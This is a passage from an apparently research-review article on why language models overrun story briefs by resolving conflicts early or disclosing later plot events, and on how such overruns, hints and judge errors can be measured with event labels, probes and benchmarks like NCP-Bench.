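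Rigby and colleagues conclude that none of the studies they reviewed isolates the effect of inherited story patterns. Their argument is also hard to test, because they sometimes count the effects of post-training as effects of pretraining. For example, models are bad at playing villains, and the researchers who found this attributed it to safety training. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training itself reflects human text, where kind characters are more common.

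Inheritance from human stories also doesn't fully explain the timing. If a model learned from those stories that conflicts get resolved, it should also have learned when, but GPT-4 placed its climaxes earlier than human screenwriters did. The explanation works better if the model learned its pace mainly from very short stories and applied it to scenes from longer ones. In that case, it should tend to resolve a conflict after a similar number of words whether the outline has four parts or forty.

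Models are also trained on plenty of long fiction. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) points out that the Books3 collection, which Meta used to train its Llama models, contains roughly 60,000 works of fiction, yet models still struggle to write a good novel. Elkins hypothesizes that safety and preference training may discourage conflict, and that instruction tuning may reward literal compliance over exploration. Elkins's experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, before chatbots were common, produced wilder writing, including invitations to smoke weed. But those experiments also used different models, settings and prompts, and more human involvement, so they can't show that post-training made the writing tamer.

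Elkins also considers a cause that has little to do with rewards. A good plot twist takes planning, because it must be surprising when it comes and seem inevitable afterwards. A model normally writes from beginning to end without revising. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model chose its rhyme words before writing a line of verse, but this is planning only a line or two ahead, while a novel requires planning over hundreds of pages. A model that can't plan a long delay may resolve the plot early because it has nothing else prepared.

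Models also favor different stories. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025 to plan a story by choosing 20 of 200 possible features of plot, style, character and setting, and repeated this 160 times for each instruction. Under the basic instruction, any two of GPT-5's lists shared about nine choices, while two of Qwen-Max's shared about three. Chance alone would give two. The differences between models were usually larger than those between instructions to aim for quality or creativity. This suggests that developers' decisions matter, but it doesn't show which ones, because each company chooses both its pretraining text and its post-training.

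The OLMo versions avoid that problem because all four share their pretraining. Researchers could give each version the same half-finished stories and the same instruction, without the words "to its conclusion", and mark where each continuation resolves the conflict. If the base model resolved it as early as the others, post-training couldn't be the main cause.

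## Why do models overrun when the prompt tells them where to stop?

The brief for part 2 of Mara's story ends when her brother refuses to answer. Whatever pace a model learned in training, it may write past this plain stopping point for four reasons that apply while it is writing. The prompt may contain the later events, the brief may have too few events to fill the requested length, and an instruction not to do something may be too weak. The model may also tend to move on to the next event as soon as it finishes the current one.

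None of the controlled experiments below counted overruns. Most tested secret words, banned words or formatting rules, so their evidence is indirect.

### Should the prompt include later events?

In the post *Story engine*, a Sudowrite user describes putting the color of a room in a later beat. The model didn't have that beat when it wrote an earlier one, so it gave the room a different color. When the user put the color in a general notes box instead, the model got it right but mentioned it too early.

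Events raise the same problem as harmless details such as the color of a room. If the prompt for part 2 leaves out the letter, the model may have the brother refuse because the drawer holds their mother's medical records, which part 4 will then contradict. If the prompt includes the letter, the model may have Mara read it two parts early.

Earlier material similarly influences the text that writers' tools generate. Novelcrafter's *What does the summary/outline do to the AI generation?* warns writers that a red ball mentioned in the summary of chapter two may come up again.

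Holtzman and West (2026) tested this pull in *Can You Keep a Secret?* They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story on any subject without mentioning the word or hinting at it. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

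| Model | Right when told not to reveal the word | Right when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained the secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens. With up to 20 guesses per story, Opus named the exact word for 14 of its own 30 stories.

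The stricter instruction mostly pushed the stories toward the opposite of the secret word. When told to avoid everything associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The guessing model then chose the wrong story far more often than chance, so the secret word was still affecting the text. Similarly, a model that is given the whole outline and told to hide the ending might have Mara's brother talk about their father's funeral a little too much.

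The effect was stronger when the secret was in the user's message than in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. For DeepSeek, the share of correct guesses rose from 78% to 94%. Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leak, while one with 70 billion leaked the secret 84% of the time. Larger models therefore don't necessarily leak less, though Opus and DeepSeek did no better than chance at guessing the secret from GPT-5.4's stories.

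These stories are only a rough guide to what happens with an outline. The secret was almost the only content in the prompt, and Holtzman and West expect that a longer prompt might mask its influence. But a later event in an outline belongs to the story, so the model can use it much more easily than an unrelated word. The readers were also models. A story that faintly suggests lighthouses doesn't count as early disclosure unless a reader could work out a fact from it.

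### Too few events for the length

Suppose a brief contains two events and asks for 800 words, and the model normally narrates an event every 150 words. These numbers are only illustrative:

events that fit = 800 / 150 ≈ 5

events missing from the brief = 5 − 2 = 3

The model can slow down and spend 400 words on each event, or it can add about three more events. If the prompt includes the outline, the model can take the next three events from it. If not, the model can invent some, and ending the quarrel is an obvious choice. A brief can therefore encourage an overrun even when it says clearly where to stop, because the word count requires more story than the events provide.

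The stories models actually write often have more events per word than this. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, OLMo's stories averaged about nine events in 1,206 tokens (roughly 900 words), or one event every 100 words. At that pace, an 800-word part would hold eight events, six more than the brief supplies. Wan and Chen's system plans ten chapters for a 10,000-word story, so each chapter description would need about ten events.

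The calculation assumes that a model keeps its usual pace when it has more room, and the same study gives some reason to doubt this. Across its four models, the average gap between events ranged from 220 to 661 characters. Judging by those gaps, the longest stories were probably at least about twice as long as the shortest, but no model averaged more than one and a half times as many events as another, so the models that wrote longer stories evidently spaced their events further apart. However, this compares different models, and the prompt was only "Write a long story." A better test would give one model the same two-event brief at 300, 800 and 2,000 words and count the events it included from later parts of the story.

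Length is also unpredictable from one attempt to the next. For *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, researchers gave each model the same instructions five times. One task was a story in 100 chapters, with a target of about 20,000 words:

- GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words, with a standard deviation of 326, about a third of the average.
- LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long output, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866.
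- Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two chapters and about 176 words every time, which is very consistent and almost useless.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones come much closer to a target length. All three also fell far short of the target, so the results don't show models filling space with later events. They do suggest that a brief that fits on one attempt may not fit on the next. If lengths varied by a third around 800 words, many drafts would run between about 530 and 1,070 words, enough for roughly four to seven events at 150 words each.

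The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. When Qwen2.5-3B had to write a diary with 40 sections, its attention to the instructions rose at the start of each section. After about 1,500 tokens, this attention fell to almost nothing and the text became repetitive. If a brief loses influence in the same way, it would be weakest near the end of a long part, where the model has to stop. The researchers treat the link between attention and repetition as a correlation, and they observed it in a very small model.

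### How well do models follow prohibitions?

A writer who notices an overrun will probably add a prohibition, such as "Do not open the drawer," but users report mixed results. In *AI Consistency & Workflow Limitations Overview*, a Sudowrite user complains that characters who shouldn't recognize each other keep showing hints of recognition, even when the instructions emphasize that they don't. Ma and colleagues describe a similar case in a *Halloween* game, where a rule prohibited Laurie from becoming aware of Michael until he escaped from Smith's Grove. Under pressure from the troublemaking player, the narrator model had her call out "Michael... Is that you?" before he escaped.

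In a post titled *Premature story/conversation end by Mistral-7b-Instruct*, another user shared the prompt for a fantasy game that ran on Mistral-7B, an early small model. The prompt included the line "Do not write endings or drive toward conclusions," but after a few exchanges the model had the hero find the magic orb and save the land. The formatting may be part of the cause, because the prompt also had an end-of-sequence token straight after the instruction, where it doesn't belong.

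In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, uses a single word that the prompt bans. Each of 2,500 questions had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The prompt asked for a one-word answer but banned that word. Rana first measured the word's probability without the ban, which the paper calls semantic pressure, and then collected 16 answers to each question with the ban in place.

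When the pressure was below 0.2, 5% of the answers contained the banned word. When it was 0.8 or higher, 44% did. The fitted curve is:

chance of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × pressure))

When a model uses a word the prompt banned, the ban has usually reduced the word's probability too little or barely changed it. A ban can also backfire by naming the word, which is a common explanation for these failures. The ban had made the word more likely in 27% of the questions where it failed, and in 13% of those where it worked. Rana suggests wording bans so that they don't name the word, but hasn't tested this.

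Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that a ban can backfire in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts that named a topic, banned a word with "do not mention", and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The banned word was usually more likely soon after the ban than after the longest filler text. But having just read the word could make it more likely even without a ban, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of "do not". Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also weren't trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no rebound.

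Bans worked much better in the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using five obvious related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models describe the words on 194 Italian cards in at most 30 words each. Gemma-3-4B avoided the forbidden words and their close relatives on 34% of cards when the prompt didn't include the list, and on 91% when the prompt banned them. GPT-OSS-20B avoided them on 97% of cards when it could reason before answering and on 72% when it couldn't.

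The difference probably comes from the number of good alternatives. The question about France has no other good one-word answer, but there are many ways to describe a word and even more ways to continue a scene. That should make a ban easier to follow in fiction. However, the event a writer needs to ban is often the most likely one. In a story about a locked drawer, for example, someone tends to open it.

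A story also gives the model many chances to break the ban. If each sentence had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one breach in 50 sentences (about 800 words) would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The 2% is invented, and the calculation treats sentences as independent, but it shows why a high success rate in 30-word descriptions doesn't guarantee success in a chapter.

Banning a word is also easier than banning an event. A story could have Mara unfold a page in her father's handwriting, dated last week, without using the word "letter". Holtzman and West's stories similarly left out the secret word but kept its subject.

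### Too many instructions at once

The stopping point is usually one of many instructions. A prompt for a chapter may also set the narrator's point of view, the tense, the style, the word count and a list of facts about each character. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with one to twelve constraints at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check every answer. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

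The failures were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each constraint multiply. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet all of eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, met all its constraints at least half the time when given up to six, but not when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

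For overruns, the success rate of the single instruction to stop matters more than the chance of following everything. That rate also drops as instructions accumulate. On average, each extra constraint cut the success rate of the others to about 92% of its previous level:

average success rate with *k* constraints = 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Compliance suffered about twice as much for constraints on structure as for constraints on words, and it suffered most for constraints that a model has to track throughout the text. Staying within a brief also requires this, because the model must track which events have happened and how much room is left. But Vasileva didn't test whether models stay within a brief, and some of the constraints tested, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet, are stranger than anything in a normal brief.

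Other studies also find that models follow instructions less reliably when they are given more of them. In an experiment in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) with 10 to 160 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule by the time there were 80. The paper also reports that models follow even a single constraint less well as a conversation gets longer. Compliance may not fall steadily as instructions are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, in which the strongest models continued to perform well as the number of required keywords grew, then got worse quickly past a certain point. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that order matters too, with most models following the constraints at the start of a list best, but Claude and Gemini models doing better with later ones.

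### Does the model already have the next event in mind?

As a model writes, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and uses them to predict the next token. If the hidden states when the brother refuses already contain information about the drawer being opened, stopping there interrupts a continuation that is already under way. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* looked for signs of this in 2,000 stories, 500 from each of four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters.

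GPT-6 Sol found 23,355 events in the stories and labeled each by what it changed. An internal event changes a character's mind or feelings. A social event, such as Mara's brother refusing to answer, changes a relationship. A world-state event, such as opening the drawer, changes something physical. An event can have several labels. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the events found in them.

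The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the hidden states. At the end of each event, the probes predicted the labels of the events still to come. For comparison, other classifiers made the same predictions from the text alone, without access to the hidden states. The table gives the results for the next event as average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks true cases above false ones:

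| Model | Label frequency only | Better of two main text-only predictors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The hidden-state probes beat the label frequencies for at least four events ahead in every model, but they reliably beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event.

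### Steering the next event

The researchers also tried to use this information to change the stories. They found the direction in the hidden states that the probe used to predict a social event, then used a method called steering, which pushed the hidden states in that direction or the opposite one at every step of a new story.

It worked in OLMo at the two highest of six strengths. At the second-highest strength, pushing towards social events raised their average share from 39% to 57%, and pushing away from them lowered it to 15%. At the highest strength, the shares were 67% and 8%, but seven of the 100 stories pushed towards social events contained no events.

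Steering failed in Gemma. At moderate strength, both steering directions reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories became incoherent. At the two highest strengths, every steered story was incoherent. Yet the probes predicted Gemma's next events better than any other model's, so being able to read information from a model doesn't mean that changing that information will control the story.

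### Why this isn't evidence of a fixed plan

The probes predicted only the kinds of events, not the specific events. More than half of all the events were labeled "world-state", which could mean Mara opening the drawer or the house burning down. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that a model overruns because it has already planned its next four events and is working through them.

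The forecasts beyond the next event can also be explained without a hidden plan. An unresolved quarrel makes another social event likely, and a reader could guess that from the text alone. Even the extra information about the next event could be a by-product of predicting the current sentence. For example, the hidden state after a refusal may contain a lot of information about anger, and anger is also a good predictor of what comes next.

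The steering test doesn't settle the question either. The steering began at the end of the prompt and continued through the whole story, so it changed the general mix of events, including the shares of internal and world-state events. To show that the model had planned an event, researchers would have to alter the hidden state at one point, such as just after the refusal, and see a particular later event change along with the text that prepares for it.

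The results fit the weaker idea that a model finishing one event already leans towards a certain kind of next event. This could make stopping harder, because the end-of-sequence token has to compete with a partly prepared continuation. But the stories had no briefs, and each ended wherever the model stopped. Researchers could test the idea by training a probe at the last event of a brief to predict whether the model will stop or carry on into the next part.

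## How can an overrun be measured?

To find out how often models overrun, or whether a remedy works, someone has to separate the events that a brief assigns from those that belong to later parts. A simple procedure does this:

1. List the events in every brief of the outline, each with the number of its part. Part 2 of Mara's story has three: she finds the drawer, she asks her brother about it, and he refuses to answer.
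2. List the events that the generated text narrates.
3. Match the two lists.
4. Label each narrated event as assigned (this part's brief includes it), later (a later brief includes it) or unplanned (no brief includes it).

In the failed version of part 2, the brother gives Mara the key instead of refusing:

| Event in the text | Place in the outline | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mara finds the drawer | Part 2 | Assigned |
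| She asks her brother about it | Part 2 | Assigned |
| He hands her the key | None | Unplanned |
| She opens the drawer | Part 3 | Later |
| She reads that their father is alive | Part 4 | Later |

Three scores follow from the labels:

coverage = assigned events narrated / events in the brief = 2/3

overrun share = later events / all events narrated = 2/5

unplanned share = unplanned events / all events narrated = 1/5

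These are simple measures defined here for the example, not an established benchmark.

### Why coverage isn't enough

Suppose the brother does refuse, and Mara then picks the lock and reads the letter. Coverage is now 3/3, the same as for a perfect part 2. Only the overrun share differs, at 2/5 for this version and zero for the perfect one.

Other common scores also miss overruns. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) splits a generated text and the original into events, aligns them, and scores their similarity, coverage and order separately. Mara's events would score well on order because she opens the drawer before she reads the letter, as the outline says. Plan-following scores, such as the per-chapter scores in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), have the same weakness if they only check whether the planned content appears. Consistency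 error density (CED), the number of continuity errors per 10,000 words, would not detect an overrun that contradicts nothing.

The overrun share has weaknesses too. If the model pads part 2 with five unplanned events, such as a phone call and a power cut, the share falls from 2/5 to 2/10, although the letter is just as spoiled. It therefore helps to report the number of later events as well, and how many parts ahead the furthest one lies (two, for the letter). The share can also miss a premature resolution. If Mara decides that she can live without knowing, no later event has happened and the share is zero, so a judge also has to check whether the conflict is still open at the end of the part.

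### Where does one event end and the next begin?

The scores also depend on how finely the text is divided into events. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* gave its annotating model detailed rules for this. An event must establish a meaningful new state of the story, so minor actions and intermediate steps don't count on their own. Closely connected changes form a single event, as when a character discovers a hidden key and takes it with her.

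Under that rule, an annotator could treat the brother handing over the key and Mara opening the drawer as one event. The same text would then contain four events instead of five. Its unplanned share would fall from 1/5 to zero, and its overrun share would rise from 2/5 to 2/4.

The annotating model, GPT-6 Sol, didn't always divide a story the same way. The researchers ran it three times on 30 stories and compared the passages it picked out. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the runs scored 0.71 for exact matches and 0.84 when passages only had to overlap substantially. Human readers also disagreed with some of the model's choices. Three annotators looked at 77 passages that contained some action but that the model hadn't picked, and at least two of them considered 29% of the passages main events. The overrun share for a single short text is therefore a rough figure. Averages over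 many texts are more useful, as long as the same model divides all of them by the same rules.

Another option is to skip the second list and ask a judge whether each planned event happens in the text. This measures coverage and counts later events, but misses unplanned ones. *StoryEngine* (2026), a system for video stories, checks its plans this way. For each shot, a judge model gets the text and a shuffled list of ten required events and six false ones, with nothing to show which is which. It labels each event clear, partial or none, and a clear label counts only after the supporting quotation is checked. A test for overruns could shuffle events from later parts into the same list, so the judge wouldn't know which answers count as faults.

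### Memories, dreams and half-finished events

Matching is harder than it looks, because a text can refer to an event without narrating it. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, faced this problem when they matched the sentences of plot summaries to the chapters of 150 novels. They wanted to compare which parts of a book people and models consider important. But a sentence in a summary is much like an item in an outline, so their instructions are useful here too. The judge model received the summary and one chapter at a time, and answered yes or no for each sentence under these rules:

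- The event in the chapter must be the exact event that the sentence describes.
- A sentence that describes several events matches if at least one of them happens.
- A chapter that only mentions an earlier event doesn't match, because the event has to be happening there.
- The prompt lists the sentences that matched earlier chapters, and asks for extra care before matching them again.

The last two rules work well for memories. If Mara thinks back in part 3 to finding the drawer, the judge shouldn't count the discovery twice. The first two rules need adjustment for outlines. In the outline, Mara picks the lock in part 3, so a judge that requires the exact event might label opening the drawer with a key as unplanned, which would halve the overrun share. Matching on the change an event produces works better. The item for part 4 combines an action (Mara reads a letter) with a revelation (her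 father is alive), so it should be split into two entries before matching.

The rule about earlier events also misses cases where a model skips an event and then refers to it as if it had already happened. In a *Zombieland* game played by Ma and colleagues, Tallahassee had not yet met Columbus, but the narrator model skipped their meeting and described the two as having driven together "for a few days". Mentioning an event as past should therefore count as an overrun if the event hasn't happened yet in the story.

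Ma and colleagues gave their own judge some rules for unfinished events. Plans, intentions and things about to happen don't count as having happened, and a character's statement isn't automatically true. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* accepts an attempt as an event if the attempt is itself a major development, but only 1–2% of the events in its stories were attempts. Combining these rules suggests the following labels for part 2:

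| What the text says | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| Mara takes out a lock pick | Not a later event yet |
| She tries the lock and fails | Partial, reported separately |
| An hour after reading the letter, she calls the police | Later |
| She dreams about reading the letter | Not a later event, but possibly early disclosure |
| Her brother says the drawer is empty | Not a later event, since he may be lying |
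| Her brother says Dad doesn't want her in there | Not a later event, but early disclosure |

### How can hints be measured?

The remark about Dad gives away the ending without narrating any event from the plan. Detecting early disclosure therefore requires a separate list of secrets, showing which part should reveal each one and which characters may know it before then.

A vaguer hint, such as a brother who talks a little too much about the funeral, may not match anything on the list. Holtzman and West's guessing test, in which a model reads two stories and picks the one written with a given secret, could detect such a hint. Researchers would generate part 2 from two outlines that differ only in what the letter says, then check whether a reader can tell which text came from which outline.

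They showed every pair in both orders because several models favored one position. The results also depended on which model read the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 picked correctly between its own stories 78% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly between the same stories 87% of the time, so a weak reader can miss leaks in a story.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used paired versions to separate leaks from lucky guesses. In one of the 480 scenes, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A character who doesn't know the language overhears them, and a companion asks what they were saying. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but the character shouldn't be able to answer. A twin of the scene hides a different object in a different place. The score is:

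net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

A model that guesses should name both facts about equally often and score around zero. Eleven open models averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know, and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of them answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive. Asking a model about a character's limits therefore can't replace checking what the model writes.

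Most of the newer commercial models did far better in the main tests. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point, while Claude Opus 5.5 peaked at 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 36. These figures, published in October 2026, measure early disclosure in short scenes with one hidden fact. They don't show whether the same models keep to a brief.

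Zhang also found that small changes to the prompt could reverse a result. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene information changed. A test of overruns that uses a single prompt format could be just as misleading.

### How reliable are LLM judges at this task?

Zhang could score replies with a simple program, because every hidden fact combined one of 12 objects with one of 12 places. The program agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. Stories have no such fixed vocabulary, so in practice a person or another language model has to score them.

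Hicke and colleagues tested how well eleven models could find events from a summary in chapters of four novels, using 172 matches that two experts had agreed on. The score, F1, penalizes both missed and false matches, and 100 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88, GPT-5.2 83 and Gemma 3 27B 70. Two simpler programs, which compared words or overall meaning, scored 22 and 25. Before the experts discussed their matches, their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the closest available test of the matching step, but it used whole chapters of published novels. A short scene should be easier to check, unless it is full of hints and half-finished actions.

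The same study gives a reason not to extract events by asking a model for a summary. When models summarized the full text of a novel, most concentrated on the ending more than human writers did. In a text that overruns, the events from later parts of the story come at the end, so a summary with that bias could keep the letter and drop the brother's refusal. That would overstate the overrun and understate the coverage. Hicke and colleagues tested only whole books, so the bias may not appear when the text is a few hundred words long.

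Planting known errors is a good way to test a judge. *PACE* (2026) tested a judge that compared a screenplay with its breakdown into scenes and shots, counting missing and invented events separately. Of the 18 planted errors, 14 were of a kind the judge could measure. The judge identified 71% of those correctly and detected 93% in some form. But its precision was only 0.37, so most of the errors it reported didn't correspond to a planted one. All of these rates are imprecise because the sample is small.

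False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts overrun, and a judge catches 90% of overruns but also flags 10% of the texts that stop in the right place. It will flag 45 real overruns and 95 innocent texts. The measured rate is then 14%, almost three times the true 5%, and two-thirds of the reported overruns aren't real. If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

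true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%

A researcher could measure both of the judge's error rates, missed overruns and false alarms, by planting overruns. They would collect texts that stop where they should, add the opening of the next part to half of them, and see which ones the judge flags. The added text would have to join smoothly, or the researcher would learn little about how the judge handles the cases that matter, where the story continues into the next part without a break.

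### Overruns in interactive stories

In interactive stories, which have no separate briefs, the simplest way to measure an overrun is to check whether the most important event happens too early. In the detective game described in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), a suspect should confess only after the player has completed the game's earlier phases. The study counted a resolution as premature if the confession came before the player had experienced the full setup. Among affected players, the confession came after an average of 33.6 turns of conversation, often ending the mystery in under 20 minutes. This measure doesn't count clues and revelations that come out early without a confession.

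NCP-Bench, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built from 100 film plots, checks much more. NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation". Each game starts with three records:

- **Plot steps**, about 15 per film. Each one names the event that starts it and the lasting change it produces.
- **A fact ledger**, which lists what is currently true, with about 17 facts at the start. It includes things that haven't happened yet. In *Iron Man*, one entry says that Tony Stark hasn't started building any armor.
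- **Commitments**, about 12 rules that stay fixed throughout the game. An ordering commitment requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal. An invariant must stay true for part of the story, as when the player remains undercover until someone exposes them. An achievement is a goal the player must reach, such as obtaining the evidence.

The "not yet" facts let a judge treat many overruns as contradictions. For Mara, the ledger would record that the drawer is locked and that she doesn't know her father is alive.

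Each turn then works as follows:

1. A player model, which sees only the story so far, enters an action. In the main test, its instructions are to be difficult, for example by trying to skip ahead or accusing someone without evidence.
2. The narrator model, which is the one being tested, replies in at most 150 words. Its prompt includes the current plot step, the facts and the commitments.
3. A judge model looks for three kinds of conflict: the reply contradicts a fact, breaks a commitment or ignores the player's action. If it finds one, a second check reconsiders the verdict.
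4. A confirmed conflict ends the game. Otherwise the program updates the ledger and records any plot steps and commitments that are now complete.

A game also ends after 100 turns or when the player reaches every required achievement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both player and judge in the main test. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its games still free of conflict after 20 turns.

| Narrator | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player's action ignored |
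|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of games, and one reply can cause several kinds of conflict. These shares understate the differences between models because the games varied so much in length. GPT-5.2 broke a commitment about once every 137 turns, and Kimi-K2.5 about once every five. None of these models is current, so the results don't establish how often the best models of late 2026 would fail.

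GPT-5.2 may also have lasted longer because it advanced the story slowly. Its games had covered about 10% of the plot steps when they ended, while DeepSeek-V3.2's had covered 15% in half as many turns. A narrator that never lets Mara near the drawer can't open it too early, so a low overrun score means little without a coverage score.

A narrator can advance the plot quickly and still avoid conflicts. One of the researchers played the narrator of *Iron Man* and completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In a second session, the researcher tried to last as long as possible and reached 100 turns, but completed only five plot steps. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in the same film and completed one step. The two human sessions covered one film and one person, who presumably knew the rules well, so they show that the task is possible but not how well an ordinary game master would do.

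### Why a broken commitment isn't always an overrun

The three kinds of commitment fail in different ways. A broken ordering commitment is usually an overrun, because a later event has happened without the earlier one it should follow. A broken invariant may be early disclosure, as when the terrorists in *Iron Man* learn about the armor too soon, or a wrong turn that appears nowhere in the plan. An achievement commitment breaks when the goal becomes impossible, for example if the narrator burns evidence the player needs. Ma and colleagues don't report the three kinds separately, so the range of 24% to 54% isn't a rate of overruns.

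The benchmark also misses some overruns. The judge reports an ordering conflict only if the narrator skips a required earlier event. If Mara opened the drawer and then read the letter in a single reply, the judge would report no conflict because the events are in order. In a story written from briefs, that reply would clearly be an overrun of two parts.

Other overruns appear in the table as fact conflicts. The *Zombieland* case is one, because the ledger recorded that the two men hadn't met. The paper's examples of early disclosure are also spread across different records. The ledger covered Buzz Lightyear, a plot step covered Indiana Jones's fear of snakes, and a commitment covered Laurie's awareness of Michael. A count based on any one of these records would have missed the other two examples.

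### Cooperative players, better memory and different judges

Ma and colleagues ran further tests with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In one test, the player cooperated with the story. In another, they used the difficult player again but gave the narrator HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier parts of the interaction.

| Test | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player's action ignored |
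|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22.2 | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 9% | 18% |
| Difficult player, HiAgent memory | 30.1 | 59% | 4% | 38% |

GPT-4o-mini broke a commitment about once every 512 turns with a cooperative player and once every 85 turns with one who caused trouble. So most of the broken commitments in the main test probably came from the pressure to skip ahead. NCP-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how often a model overruns when a writer simply asks for the next scene.

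The memory system reduced broken commitments even further, but the narrator ignored the player's actions almost three times as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that the condensed memory loses details of what the player did. Neither change helped the model finish a story, since the plain version reached every required achievement in two of its 100 games and the other two versions in none.

The choice of judge also mattered. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator and a difficult player, GPT-5.4-mini found commitment conflicts in 26% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 32% and GPT-5.2 in 41%. Chance may explain part of the difference, because each judge oversaw its own set of 100 games. But the spread between judges is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as narrators in the main results, so rates from different judges aren't comparable.

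Human experts reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o-mini games and disputed only four, all of them fact conflicts in which something in the story had arguably changed. They found no mistakes among the reported commitment conflicts. This is good evidence that the judge rarely raises false alarms, but the paper doesn't estimate how many conflicts the judge missed. Someone would have to read the replies the judge passed to find them.

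## How does an overrun cause continuity errors?

Suppose the model has written the failed version of part 2, in which Mara opens the drawer and reads the letter. It now gets the brief for part 3, in which she picks the lock. If the model follows this brief, the story will contain a continuity error, because the drawer is already open.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, checked story outlines for such conflicts by splitting each event into facts that must be true before it and facts that are true after it. Mara's story gives these:

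| Event | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2, as written: she opens the drawer with the key | The drawer is locked | The drawer is open |
| Part 2, as written: she reads the letter | She doesn't know that her father is alive | She knows |
| Part 3, as planned: she picks the lock | The drawer is locked | The drawer is open |
| Part 4, as planned: she reads the letter | She doesn't know that her father is alive | She knows |

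A contradiction arises when a fact that is true after one event conflicts with a fact that must be true before a later one. In this method, each fact lasts only until another replaces it, so a single sentence in which the brother locks the drawer again could remove the contradiction. Making Mara forget that her father is alive is much harder, so revealing a fact to a character too early can do more lasting damage than a physical event that happens too early.

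### Three ways the story can go wrong

The events of part 3 probably depend on how much of part 2 the model can see. If the prompt contains only the outline and the new brief, the model will probably have Mara pick the lock and open the drawer as if for the first time, although it was already opened in part 2. Lyu and colleagues call such repetition plot redundancy and list it as a separate fault in outlines.

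Early models tended to repeat planned material. *PlotMachines* (2020) used 50 stories to count how many paragraphs mentioned each point of an outline. In stories by the model GROVER, each point appeared in about twice as many paragraphs as in stories by human authors. However, the count relied on shared phrases, so it included paragraphs that only referred back to an earlier event. GROVER is also too old to represent current models.

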